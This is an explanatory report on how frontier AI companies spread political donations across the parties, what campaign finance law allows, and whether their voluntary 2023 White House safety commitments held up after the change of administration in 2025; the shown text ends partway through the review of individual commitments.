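# Political hedging by frontier AI companies and the credibility of their safety commitments

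## Political giving, hedging and what makes a promise credible

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 they have made public promises about safety, such as testing new models for dangerous abilities before release. Most of these promises are voluntary, and a company that drops one faces no set penalty. Leading companies gave a first set to the Biden White House in July 2023. In September 2026 technology executives signed another set, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the Trump administration. Franzen (2026) noted in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that the accord relied on corporate commitments and created no statutory regulator.

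Over the same years, these companies, their executives and their investors came to spend heavily on American elections. Petry (2026), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, put the AI and cryptocurrency industries among the biggest spenders of the 2026 midterm cycle, with more than $321 million in their super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Scholars use the term corporate political activity for everything firms do to influence or gain access to government, including donations, lobbying and public statements. Some of the AI industry's political money has gone to both parties, and some companies have changed their positions as control of government changed. People who rely on the companies' safety promises therefore have reason to worry that a pledge made to satisfy one government may no longer serve a purpose under the next.

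### How money reaches American politics

The Federal Election Campaign Act generally bars corporations from giving money from their own treasuries to federal candidates, the parties' federal accounts or ordinary political action committees (PACs). The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the act. According to the FEC's *Registering as an SSF*, a company may still set up its own PAC, pay for election advertising that it does not coordinate with a candidate, and contribute to super PACs.

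A corporate PAC gives its contributors' money, not the company's. The company may pay the PAC's running costs, but federal regulations in the eCFR forbid it to repay a contributor through a bonus or an expense account. The PAC may ask only stockholders, executives, administrative staff and their families for money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024). Each person may give it up to $5,000 a year. Once the PAC has enough contributors and recipients to qualify as a "multicandidate" committee, it may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election, under the 2025–26 figures in the FEC's *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs*. Primaries and general elections count separately. The PAC files public reports of its receipts and payments, so outsiders can see how it divides its money between the parties.

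Super PACs date from 2010. The Supreme Court ruled that year in *Citizens United v. FEC* that corporations and unions may spend treasury money on "independent expenditures", which are messages for or against a candidate that are not coordinated with any candidate or party. The Court reasoned that uncoordinated spending carries no risk of an exchange of money for favours. A federal appeals court then concluded in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the government had no grounds to limit contributions to groups that only make independent expenditures. A super PAC may therefore take any amount from a person or a company, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Federal contractors and foreign nationals may not contribute. The contractor ban applies to AI companies that sell directly to federal agencies, but their executives may still give their own money.

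Super PACs must name their donors to the FEC, but a named donor may itself be a group with hidden backers. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* cautioned that the original source of the money does not necessarily appear. Timing can also hide the source. Petry described groups that moved money through other committees shortly before a primary, so voters learned the source only after voting.

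A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit "social welfare" organisation named after a paragraph of the tax code. It may lobby without limit, and it may campaign for or against candidates so long as campaigning is not its primary activity (Chung, 2025, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). The tax authorities set no fixed percentage for this limit and instead weigh money, staff time and purpose case by case. They proposed firmer rules in 2013 but never finished them, and Congress has since used spending bills to block new ones. A 501(c)(4) reports the size of gifts, generally those of $5,000 or more, but does not have to name the donors in its tax filing. It may have to name some contributors to the FEC when it pays for election advertising itself, but otherwise the public usually does not learn who they are. By Petry's count, nonprofits and shell companies that do not disclose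 their donors spent at least $1.9 billion on federal races in 2024, nearly double the 2020 figure.

Inaugural funds pay for the ceremony and festivities when a president takes office. The president-elect appoints an inaugural committee, which may accept corporate money in any amount, according to the FEC's *Inaugural committee reports*. The committee must name every donor who gave $200 or more, but its report isn't due until the 90th day after the ceremony, when the new administration has already been making decisions.

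Executives and investors may also give as private individuals. In 2025–26 a person may give $3,500 to a candidate per election and $44,300 a year to the general account of a national party committee. Party money became more useful on 30 June 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026), in *NRSC v. FEC*, still expected super PACs and 501(c)(4)s to remain attractive, because they may take unlimited sums and the national parties still may not accept corporate contributions. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump, whereas a corporate PAC may give a candidate at most $5,000 per election.

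### Whose money it is

Franzen described Brockman's gift as personal, not corporate. Writers often blur that distinction. Petry, for example, called Think Big, a super PAC in the network around a larger group, Leading the Future, "funded by OpenAI". A week earlier, OpenAI had stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that it had no employee-funded PAC. The money people associate with OpenAI came from individuals and investors. KION, a California broadcaster, reported that Brockman and several of OpenAI's top investors had together given more than $100 million to Leading the Future.

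The distinction matters when judging motive. A gift from a company's treasury reflects a decision by its management, while an executive may be acting on private beliefs and an investor may be protecting holdings in many companies whose interests differ. In 2026 OpenAI endorsed state AI safety laws of a kind that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had long argued against. The firm's two founders each gave $25 million to Leading the Future. Treating all these gifts as one donor's strategy would attribute to OpenAI a position it had publicly abandoned.

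Legal separation does not rule out influence, though. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, had advised on the network's creation, and that the head of its 501(c)(4) arm had named OpenAI as one of four funders. Leading the Future and OpenAI both denied that the company had paid anything. Readers can check part of this denial against the super PACs' public filings, but the 501(c)(4) need not name its donors, and the filings do not show who gave advice.

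Outsiders may also credit or blame a company for donations it did not make. The Center for Political Accountability's *Corporate Political Activity* observes that customers and shareholders often see a senior executive's donation as the company's own. Politicians may do the same, in which case an executive's donation can give the company some protection even if nobody at the company planned it.

### Hedging and its look-alikes

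Electoral hedging means spreading political money, contacts or public positions so that the firm is protected whichever party wins. The term comes from finance, where an investor gives up some potential gain to avoid a heavy loss. A political hedge therefore makes sense only while the outcome is uncertain, and a single actor has to make it. Researchers have built an index of how evenly a firm divides its giving, but industry totals cannot show whether individual firms hedge. The Center for Political Accountability calculated that since 2010 about 62% of corporate money to six large state-level party groups went to Republican groups and 37.6% to Democratic ones. Those shares could come from firms that each gave to both parties, or from some firms that gave only to Republicans and others that gave only to Democrats.

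A donor may also support both parties out of sincere conviction. One that believes the federal government alone should regulate AI will support candidates of either party who agree, and Leading the Future, which favours a national framework over state rules, presents itself as bipartisan. The difference between conviction and hedging shows when the position starts to harm the donor's interests, because a convinced donor will keep it even after its side has lost, while a hedger will change it.

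Inaugural gifts are the clearest case of buying access rather than hedging. The Campaign Legal Center's *The Impact of Big Money and Secret Spending on Trump's Second Inauguration* called them "a sure bet", because donors already know who will occupy the Oval Office. A company that gave to every incoming president would still build up, over a decade, a record of payments to both parties, so the date of each gift is more useful than the total for telling the two apart. Bruce Freed, who leads the Center for Political Accountability, argues that politicians now often expect or even demand contributions. If he is right, some gifts are better evidence of pressure on the company than of its plans.

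Companies also follow public opinion. A firm that does so should shift when voters' views shift, even if the same party stays in power. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell this motive from others. According to Transformer, the company dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability and endorsed a stricter bill, SB 315. Republicans held the White House and Congress at the time, so the change did not follow a transfer of power. It did follow complaints from OpenAI's employees, and it came while voters were growing more anxious about AI, a few months before an election that Democrats went on to win. Each of these could explain the shift, and so could a change of mind on the merits.

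### Why a sincere promise can fail

A credible commitment is a promise that the firm will still have reason to keep when keeping it becomes costly. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000. Announcing this limit does him little good, since the seller knows the buyer would still gain by paying $18,000. But the buyer can strengthen his position by removing one of his own options. If he makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price will cost him over $21,000. That is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to take the limit seriously.

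Schelling argued that the "right" to be sued, though it sounds like a burden, allows a corporation to make promises, because lenders and customers will deal with a firm they can take to court. A voluntary safety commitment usually gives nobody the right to sue.

The underlying difficulty is time inconsistency, which means that a plan may be best for someone when they announce it but no longer best when they have to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard account in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government declares that it will never build flood defences on a certain plain, hoping that people will not settle there. People build houses anyway because they expect the government to choose to protect the houses once they are built, even though it may have meant what it said.

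An AI company can be in the same position. A promise to delay any model that fails a safety test wins goodwill and requires no sacrifice at first. Two years later, a rival may have released a stronger system and the company's own model may have failed the test, so that it would lose customers with each month of delay. The managers may be as honest as before, but their incentives have changed.

### A simple test, as an illustration

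The argument fits into one line. Let B be the firm's gain from breaking a pledge, q the chance that breaking it brings regulation or a sanction, L the cost of that regulation or sanction, and R the loss of reputation. A firm that weighs only these things keeps the pledge while

B ≤ qL + R.

In an invented example, B = 50, L = 200 and R = 20, in any unit of money. If q is 0.3, the expected cost of breaking the pledge is 0.3 × 200 + 20 = 80, which exceeds the gain of 50, so the pledge holds. If q falls to 0.05 while the firm's character and the wording of its promise stay the same, the expected cost is 0.05 × 200 + 20 = 30, and the pledge fails. The turning point is q = (50 − 20)/200 = 0.15.

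If competition pushes B up to 90, the pledge fails even at q = 0.3. If R were 50 or more, the pledge would hold with no threat of regulation at all. Research on self-regulation in other industries bears on how often reputation is that strong. The formula is useful for showing where politics enters the decision, but it simplifies how companies behave. It represents a company as a single calculating person, and it leaves out that some managers keep promises on principle and that outsiders must discover a breach before they can punish it.

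Political money can lower q. In 2025 Leading the Future and its 501(c)(4) arm ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption, which blocks or overrides state laws. If Congress removed state rules and put nothing comparable in their place, fewer officials could penalise a broken pledge. In the worked example, a firm keeps its pledge and gains nothing when q is 0.3, but breaks it for a net profit of 20 when q is 0.05. The firm would be willing to spend up to 20 on political activity that lowered q by that much.

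Money can also raise q. Groups with funding from Anthropic defended Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, when Think Big spent more than $2 million against him in a congressional primary. If a firm helped push q from 0.05 back to 0.3, it would lose its profit of 20 if it planned to break its pledges, but only the donation if it meant to keep them. Support for regulation can therefore be a costly signal, an act that shows intent because a firm without that intent would not pay for it. The signal is weaker if the rules would hurt competitors more than the donor. As a senator, JD Vance similarly warned that premature regulation could protect established companies from competition.

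Hedging can make a firm more or less likely to keep its pledge. A firm tied closely to one party might face q = 0.05 when that party governs and q = 0.35 when its opponents do. It would break its pledge under the first government (30 against 50) and keep it under the second (90 against 50). A hedged firm that faces q = 0.2 under both has an expected cost of 60, so it keeps its pledge throughout. In this case, hedging steadies the firm's conduct by reducing its exposure to either party. But if the firm's gifts win it lenient treatment from both parties, q is 0.05 whoever governs, and the firm always breaks its pledge. Evidence is needed to tell which of these effects occurs.

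A government can also punish a company for keeping its word. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after they clashed over the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and a federal appeals panel upheld the designation in September 2026. In the formula, B includes the government business that a firm could keep by giving in. A company with allies in both parties might find such pressure easier to resist.

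### Who held power, 2023 to 2027

Presidents take office on 20 January and new Congresses on 3 January, so a change of power follows the election by about two months.

| From | President | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2023 | Joe Biden (Democrat) | Republican | Democratic |
| 3 January 2025 | Biden until 20 January, then Donald Trump (Republican) | Republican | Republican |
| 3 January 2027 | Trump | Democratic | Democratic |

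Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress on 5 November 2024. Democrats took back both chambers on 3 November 2026, gaining at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen in the House. By 24 November they had secured at least 259 of the 435 House seats, their largest majority since 1990, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). The new majorities will be able to investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) points out that Trump keeps his veto. Overriding it takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House, 31 more than 259 seats provide.

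## How political hedging is measured and what it does for firms

Whether hedging makes a company more or less likely to keep its promises depends partly on what its political money buys. Most of the evidence comes from older industries and from corporate PACs, whose gifts are public. *Hedging on the Hill* (Christensen, Jin and colleagues, 2021) measured how evenly American companies divided their support between the parties and tested whether those with a more even split had steadier share prices and profits.

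### The hedging index

The index is

H = 1 − |REP − DEM| / (REP + DEM),

where REP and DEM are the numbers of Republican and Democratic candidates who received money from the firm's PACs over six years. A firm that backed 30 Republicans and 10 Democrats scores 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. It would score 1 if it had backed 20 of each, and 0 if all 40 had belonged to one party. The index equals twice the less favoured party's share of the candidates, so a score of 0.5 means that a quarter of them came from that party. It does not record which party the firm preferred.

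A senator's term lasts six years. Christensen and colleagues also cited Snyder's *Campaign Contributions as Investments* (1990) for the observation that firms gain most from long-run relationships with politicians. Snyder returned to the subject in *Long-Term Investing in Politicians; Or, Give Early, Give Often* (1992).

A firm that gives to nobody also scores 0, on the reasoning that it lacks the information and contacts a hedged firm has. The average index was 0.115 across all firms but 0.624 among those that gave, so only about 18% of the observations came from donors. The average donor drew about 31% of the candidates it supported from its less favoured party.

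Utilities had the highest industry average, at 0.461. Business equipment, which includes computer and software makers, had the lowest, at 0.061. The average for all firms rose from 0.085 in 1998 to 0.154 in 2012, then fell to 0.140 in 2016.

### Steadier share prices

The study covers 8,325 listed US firms over the election cycles from 1998 to 2016, with 34,782 observations, each of one firm in one cycle. For each observation, the researchers measured how much the share price moved from week to week in the year after the election, excluding movements shared with the market or the firm's industry. They used firm fixed effects, which compare each firm with itself in other cycles, so lasting differences between firms could not produce the result. Year fixed effects removed the influence of events that hit all firms at once, such as a financial crisis. The researchers also held constant the number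 of candidates each firm supported, to separate the balance of its giving from the amount.

Firms' share prices were less volatile after the firms became more hedged. The estimated coefficient was −0.031, so an increase of one standard deviation in the index (0.272) went with a fall in volatility of 0.84 percentage points, or 1.96% of the average volatility of 43.1%. This effect is small. On this estimate, volatility would fall by only about 7% even if a firm went from funding one party to an exactly even split.

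The association was stronger when the parties held nearly equal numbers of seats in Congress, and when indices of tax and economic policy uncertainty were high. It was weaker during gridlock, measured by how often newspapers reported partisan disagreement. This pattern makes sense if hedging protects firms against policy changes, because a deadlocked Congress enacts less new policy. If President Trump and the Democratic Congress block each other's plans after January 2027, companies may gain less from hedging.

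More hedged firms had steadier share prices with less extreme falls, and their profits, capital spending and research spending also varied less over the following five years. Their spending on acquisitions varied as much as before.

Christensen and colleagues suggest two ways in which hedging could have these effects. A firm with contacts in both parties may learn earlier what rules are coming, and it may be able to shape those rules or ease regulators' scrutiny. The researchers treat information and influence as intertwined and do not try to separate them, and steadier share prices are consistent with both. But the difference is important for a company with a safety pledge. Early information helps the company prepare for regulation without making regulation less likely, so its reasons for keeping the pledge stay the same. Influence could weaken those reasons by lowering the chance of a penalty.

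### The Clean Power Plan

The researchers looked for firmer evidence in the dispute over the Clean Power Plan, a set of limits on carbon emissions that the Obama administration proposed in June 2014 and published in final form in October 2015. The parties disagreed sharply about the plan, which mainly affected energy companies and utilities. If hedging works, hedged firms in those industries should have been more stable during the dispute than unhedged ones.

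In the year after the November 2014 election, the volatility of unhedged energy and utility firms rose 16 percentage points more than that of unhedged firms in other industries. For fully hedged energy and utility firms, the coefficients imply an extra rise of 7.7 points, about half as much. But oil prices also fell by about half in the second half of 2014, which hurt oil companies more than utilities. Utilities were much more hedged than energy companies (0.461 against 0.103 on average), so some of the apparent protection may reflect the difference between utilities and oil companies.

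For a second test, the researchers searched the *Congressional Record* for days on which Congress discussed the plan, and compared share price swings within those days with swings on other days. Unhedged energy and utility firms were more volatile on debate days, by 0.004 against an average of 0.023. Volatility rose no more for fully hedged firms in those industries than for fully hedged firms in other industries, and the researchers took this as evidence that hedging protected them. But hedged firms in other industries also became more volatile on debate days. Hedging cut an energy or utility firm's rise only from 0.004 to about 0.003 when measured against unhedged firms in other industries. The researchers repeated the test 1,000 times with randomly chosen days and firms and found no significant protective effect in 98% of these trials, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the original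 result.

Self-selection is harder to rule out. Firms choose whether to hedge, and those that do may also reduce risk in other ways. A cautious new chief executive might balance the PAC's giving and also cancel risky projects. Comparing the firm with its own past would not solve this problem, because both changes would happen at once. Christensen and colleagues checked one such possibility by controlling for financial hedging with derivatives, and their results barely changed, but they acknowledge that they could not fully rule out self-selection.

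### Why a firm might give to both parties

Companies that make political donations commonly give to both parties. In *Bipartisan Firms*, Caggiano and Rocco (2026) combined company data with campaign records from 1992 to 2020 and found that companies often supported both parties but consistently leaned towards Republicans. The Public Affairs Council's *Are Companies Realigning Toward the Democratic Party?* describes a study of more than 1,200 corporate PACs from 2010 to 2022, most of which balanced their giving between the parties.

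Caggiano and Rocco also found that rising political polarisation was associated with a 2% increase in companies' likelihood of donating and a 21.8% increase in their total contributions. Companies could be donating as insurance against a change of power, which harms them more when the parties' policies are further apart. However, the increase was concentrated in sectors that do little research, so the finding may not apply to AI companies.

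A firm can have a balanced donation record without wanting insurance. In a 1990 paper, Snyder modelled donations as investments whose value depends on the favours a candidate has promised and the candidate's chance of winning. He tested the model on House races without an incumbent from 1980 to 1986 and found, as it predicted, that business PACs gave more to candidates who were more likely to win. A PAC that favours likely winners will back safe candidates in both parties, so it can score highly on the index even if its managers have never considered a change of power.

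Investors can also affect how balanced a company's political giving is. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2026) found that after a large institutional investor bought into a company, the company's giving shifted away from politicians who mattered to its business and came to resemble the personal donations of the investor's employees. The effect was larger when the investor was more partisan or privately owned. The researchers concluded that the investors' own politics probably drove the change, rather than a plan to raise the company's profits. A company's PAC may therefore become more or less balanced for reasons that have little to do with the company's strategy.

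### What donations buy

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics, given how much government decisions are worth. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) found that the puzzle remained. Defence contractors and people connected with them gave about $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. If donations reliably bought contracts, these firms should have given far more. In addition, 40% of the Fortune 500 had no political action committee (PAC), and only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates came near the legal limit.

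Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that donations buy very few votes. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of PAC contributions and voting in Congress, and in three out of four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to reduce support for the donor's position. This evidence is hard to interpret because donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. To get around this problem, the researchers tracked individual House members over time, using the Chamber of Commerce's scores of their votes on business issues from 1978 to 1994. Changes in donations had no detectable effect on a member's score, while replacing a member with someone from the other party changed the score by 30 points or more out of 100.

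They also describe an exception, a sugar subsidy that by one estimate survived a 1985 House vote only because of the industry's donations. The industry had given about $192,000, and the subsidy was worth more than $5 billion over five years.

Ansolabehere and colleagues, writing before super PACs existed, argued that business donors have little leverage because candidates can replace their money with small gifts from individuals. This argument relies on conditions that have since changed. The average corporate PAC contribution was about $1,400, and PACs of all kinds put only about $20 million into independent spending in the 2000 elections, less than a tenth of what AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had for the 2026 midterms. A candidate can do without $1,400 more easily than without millions of dollars in advertising, and may change a position to stop a super PAC from spending that much to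 support an opponent. Studies of PAC contributions cannot show how often candidates do this.

The evidence that donors get access to politicians is stronger. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, ran a randomised experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 House offices, all of one party, asking them to meet some of its members. All the proposed attendees had donated to political campaigns, but the emails called them "local campaign donors" to a randomly chosen third of the offices and "local constituents" to the rest. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of being known as a donor from the effect of sharing the politician's views.

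About eight of the 64 offices that knew they were dealing with donors (12.5%) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with about three of the other 127 (2.4%). These numbers are small, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain, but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. Although donors met more senior people, they were no more likely to get a meeting of some kind. Of the offices that knew about the donations, 51.6% agreed to one, compared with 56.7% of the rest.

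The emails did not say that anyone had given to the particular member, so a record of giving elsewhere was enough to improve access. In a brief on the experiment, Kalla and Broockman suggested that big donors must get a hearing even more easily. They did not test this, or whether politicians welcome donors who also fund the other party, as a hedging company needs them to. Few members went on to sponsor the bill, and the share was the same in both groups, so the experiment gives little information about whether access changes policy.

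*Either with Us or Against Us* (Selling, 2023) compares companies' policy positions with their donations and with votes in Congress. It finds that members were more likely to side with firms whose money favoured their party, even if they had received none of it themselves, and less likely to side with firms that mostly funded the other party. Direct gifts to a member had a smaller effect. If these results are right, a firm that commits to one party gains support from that party and opposition from the other, while a firm that gives evenly gets less of both, which is consistent with hedging.

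Executives' personal donations can also serve their companies. Ansolabehere and colleagues thought most individuals give to politics much as they give to charity, because they care about a cause or enjoy taking part. Teso (2025), in *Influence-Seeking in U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior*, found a business motive too. He followed 401,557 leaders of 14,807 American corporations from 1999 to 2018. When a member of Congress joined a committee that dealt with issues relevant to a company, donations to that member from the company's leaders rose by 11%. A committee appointment is unlikely to change a member's ideology, so the increase suggests that the leaders were seeking influence.

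### Why the index misses most AI money

Christensen and colleagues counted the candidates a firm supports because they considered that number a better guide to its overall political activity than the dollars it gives. They reached similar conclusions when they used dollars. This is unsurprising for corporate PACs, since the law caps each gift and most fall well below the cap. The index leaves out super PAC money because none of it goes to candidates.

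Suppose a company's PAC gives $5,000 each to 20 Republicans and 20 Democrats, and the company's president personally gives $25 million to a Republican super PAC. The index is 1, the score of a perfectly hedged firm. If the index included the president's gift, the totals would be $25.1 million for Republicans and $0.1 million for Democrats, and the score would be about 0.01. Neither score is simply correct, because the gift may reflect the president's personal beliefs. But anyone who looked only at the index would not know about the gift.

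Much of what the index leaves out is personal giving. Axios' *Corporate America's leftward shift* (2024) reported on research by Reilly Steel of Columbia Law School covering more than 97,000 leaders at the 4,000 largest US firms by revenue, who together gave an average of about $535 million per election cycle. Individuals may also split their gifts between the parties less evenly than PACs do. An article from the Russell Sage Foundation traced large, repeat donors over several decades and found that each new generation was less likely to give to both parties, while corporate PACs' behaviour stayed stable. A company's PAC can therefore look even-handed while its executives are strongly partisan. The index also omits gifts to inaugural committees and 501(c)(4)s.

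A firm that gives nothing scores 0, the same as a firm that funds only one party. OpenAI, which has no PAC, would therefore score 0 even if it had built contacts with both parties through lobbying. In 1997–98, interest groups spent about ten times as much on lobbying as on PAC contributions, according to figures from Ansolabehere and colleagues.

An analyst could instead apply the formula to dollars, such as the amounts that the super PAC network Leading the Future spends on each party's candidates. Bombardini and Trebbi (2025), in *The Political Power of Firms*, argue for considering all of a company's channels of influence together. For companies in the S&P 500, they add up the estimated value of five kinds of political power, including campaign contributions, lobbying, politically motivated charitable giving and employees' votes. This measure captures far more than a PAC's list of candidates,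 but it would still miss private AI developers because the S&P 500 contains only listed companies.

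## The 2023 White House commitments after the change of president

AI companies made commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and a president with different views on AI took office eighteen months later. The companies' conduct since then is a more direct test than their donation records of whether they keep promises to politicians who have left office. Donation records show only which politicians a company has courted.

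### What the companies promised

Seven companies made the commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments.

| Commitment | What the companies agreed to do |
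|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts probe new models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, self-replication and bias |
| 2. Information sharing | Work towards sharing information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards |
| 3. Weight security | Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and disloyal insiders |
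| 4. Outside reporting | Offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who find flaws |
| 5. Marking AI content | Develop watermarks or other means of showing that audio or images came from an AI system |
| 6. Public reports | Publish the capabilities, limitations and safety test results of each major new model |
| 7. Societal risks | Prioritise research on bias, discrimination and privacy, and protect children |
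| 8. Public benefit | Develop AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, and support the training of students and workers |

Several of these commitments are promises of effort with no defined result. A company that has pledged to "invest" in cybersecurity or "work toward" sharing information can do very little without anyone being able to show that it broke its word. The Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

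Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and anything else then on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders might have had no model that the promises covered. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best model at the time.

The companies also said they "intend" the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into ...". The clause has no end date and does not mention the president, so an election cannot end the commitments by itself. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI regulation. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks since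 1 January 2026, but the 2023 commitments also cover bias, privacy and AI-generated images. The September 2026 accord is voluntary, so it does not meet the condition either. However, the clause does not specify whose regulations count, so a company could argue that state or European law has already released it from some of its promises.

### Trump revoked the order but not the commitments

The Biden administration meant the commitments to lead to binding rules. When a second group of companies joined, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and announced a forthcoming executive order on AI, which Biden signed in October 2023.

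Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 and soon signed his own, which told federal agencies to promote AI "free from ideological bias". An executive order is a president's instruction to the government, so the next president can cancel it with a signature. The 2023 commitments were the companies' own statements, so Trump could not cancel them in this way. Neither he nor the companies formally withdrew them.

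The end of Biden's order probably made companies less likely to be penalized for breaking a pledge (a lower q in the earlier formula), while competition gave them at least as much to gain from breaking it as before. If companies had been keeping their pledges because of the threat of federal rules, they should have cut back on them after January 2025, starting with those that were most burdensome and hardest for outsiders to check.

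### How well companies complied before Trump took office

The fullest assessment is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all 16 signatories. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Security for model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own published documents showed it met. The study did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

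Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement, since the commitments do not define "protecting children" or "advancing privacy".

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, although it had joined only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspected that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business practices better. If so, that group's higher scores partly reflect what its members would have done anyway.

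Compliance also varied widely between commitments. Marking AI content scored highest, at 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. Outside reporting of flaws scored only 34%. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. But only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tested their models.

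Model weight security had the lowest average score, 17%, and eleven companies received no points for it. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but it also reports that no company met all three indicators. If so, the average could be at most 20.8%, even if the other five companies met two each.) Of the 16 companies, only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. The companies had agreed to publish what they were doing only under the sixth commitment, on public reports, and a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them. The 17% is therefore a better measure of disclosure than of security. In other respects the scoring was lenient. Meta, for example, earned its point for protecting children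 by working with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some child sexual exploitation from being detected.

Wang and colleagues gathered evidence only up to 31 December 2024, twenty days before Trump took office. Their scores are a baseline from the Biden years and cannot show whether the commitments lasted under Trump.

### What happened to each commitment after January 2025

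The first sign of a retreat came in early March 2025, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, noticed that Anthropic had deleted the 2023 commitments from its Transparency Hub, the page where the company describes how it meets its voluntary pledges. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the deletion was not "a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix. He wrote, "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments."

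By 28 August 2025 Anthropic had restored the commitments, listing them fourth among eight sets of voluntary pledges. The deletion came about six weeks after the inauguration, which fits an attempt to avoid association with Biden's policies. But Anthropic had left a separate Biden-era pledge, on AI-generated sexual images, on the page throughout, and a company trying to please the new administration would have had reason to remove that too, so Clark's explanation is at least as plausible. However, the restored entry gave little more than a title. The hub linked its descriptions of Anthropic's testing, security and public reports to pledges made to the G7 countries and at a 2024 summit in Seoul, not to the 2023 commitments.

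Web pages are also weak evidence of what a company does. The best later source on actual practice is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. It covers four of the 16 signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind) and Meta. The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several of the experts who assigned the grades share its concerns. The grades also measure different things from Wang and colleagues' percentages, so comparing the two would not show a rise or fall. The documents and survey answers behind the grades are more useful here.

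Red-teaming continued. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broad range of tests and used outside testers. In July 2026 Anthropic still described testing by its own staff, independent groups, and the British and American governments. The American tester was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Trump administration's new name for the AI Safety Institute. The government testing arrangement that had earned Anthropic a point in 2024 therefore continued under the new administration.

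Companies also kept sharing information with one another. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum announced in February 2026 that they had done so, but not which companies had shared what. Sharing with governments was less certain. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

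Outside reporting of flaws carried on too. Anthropic still paid outsiders who found vulnerabilities, and Meta's bounties covered catastrophic risks.

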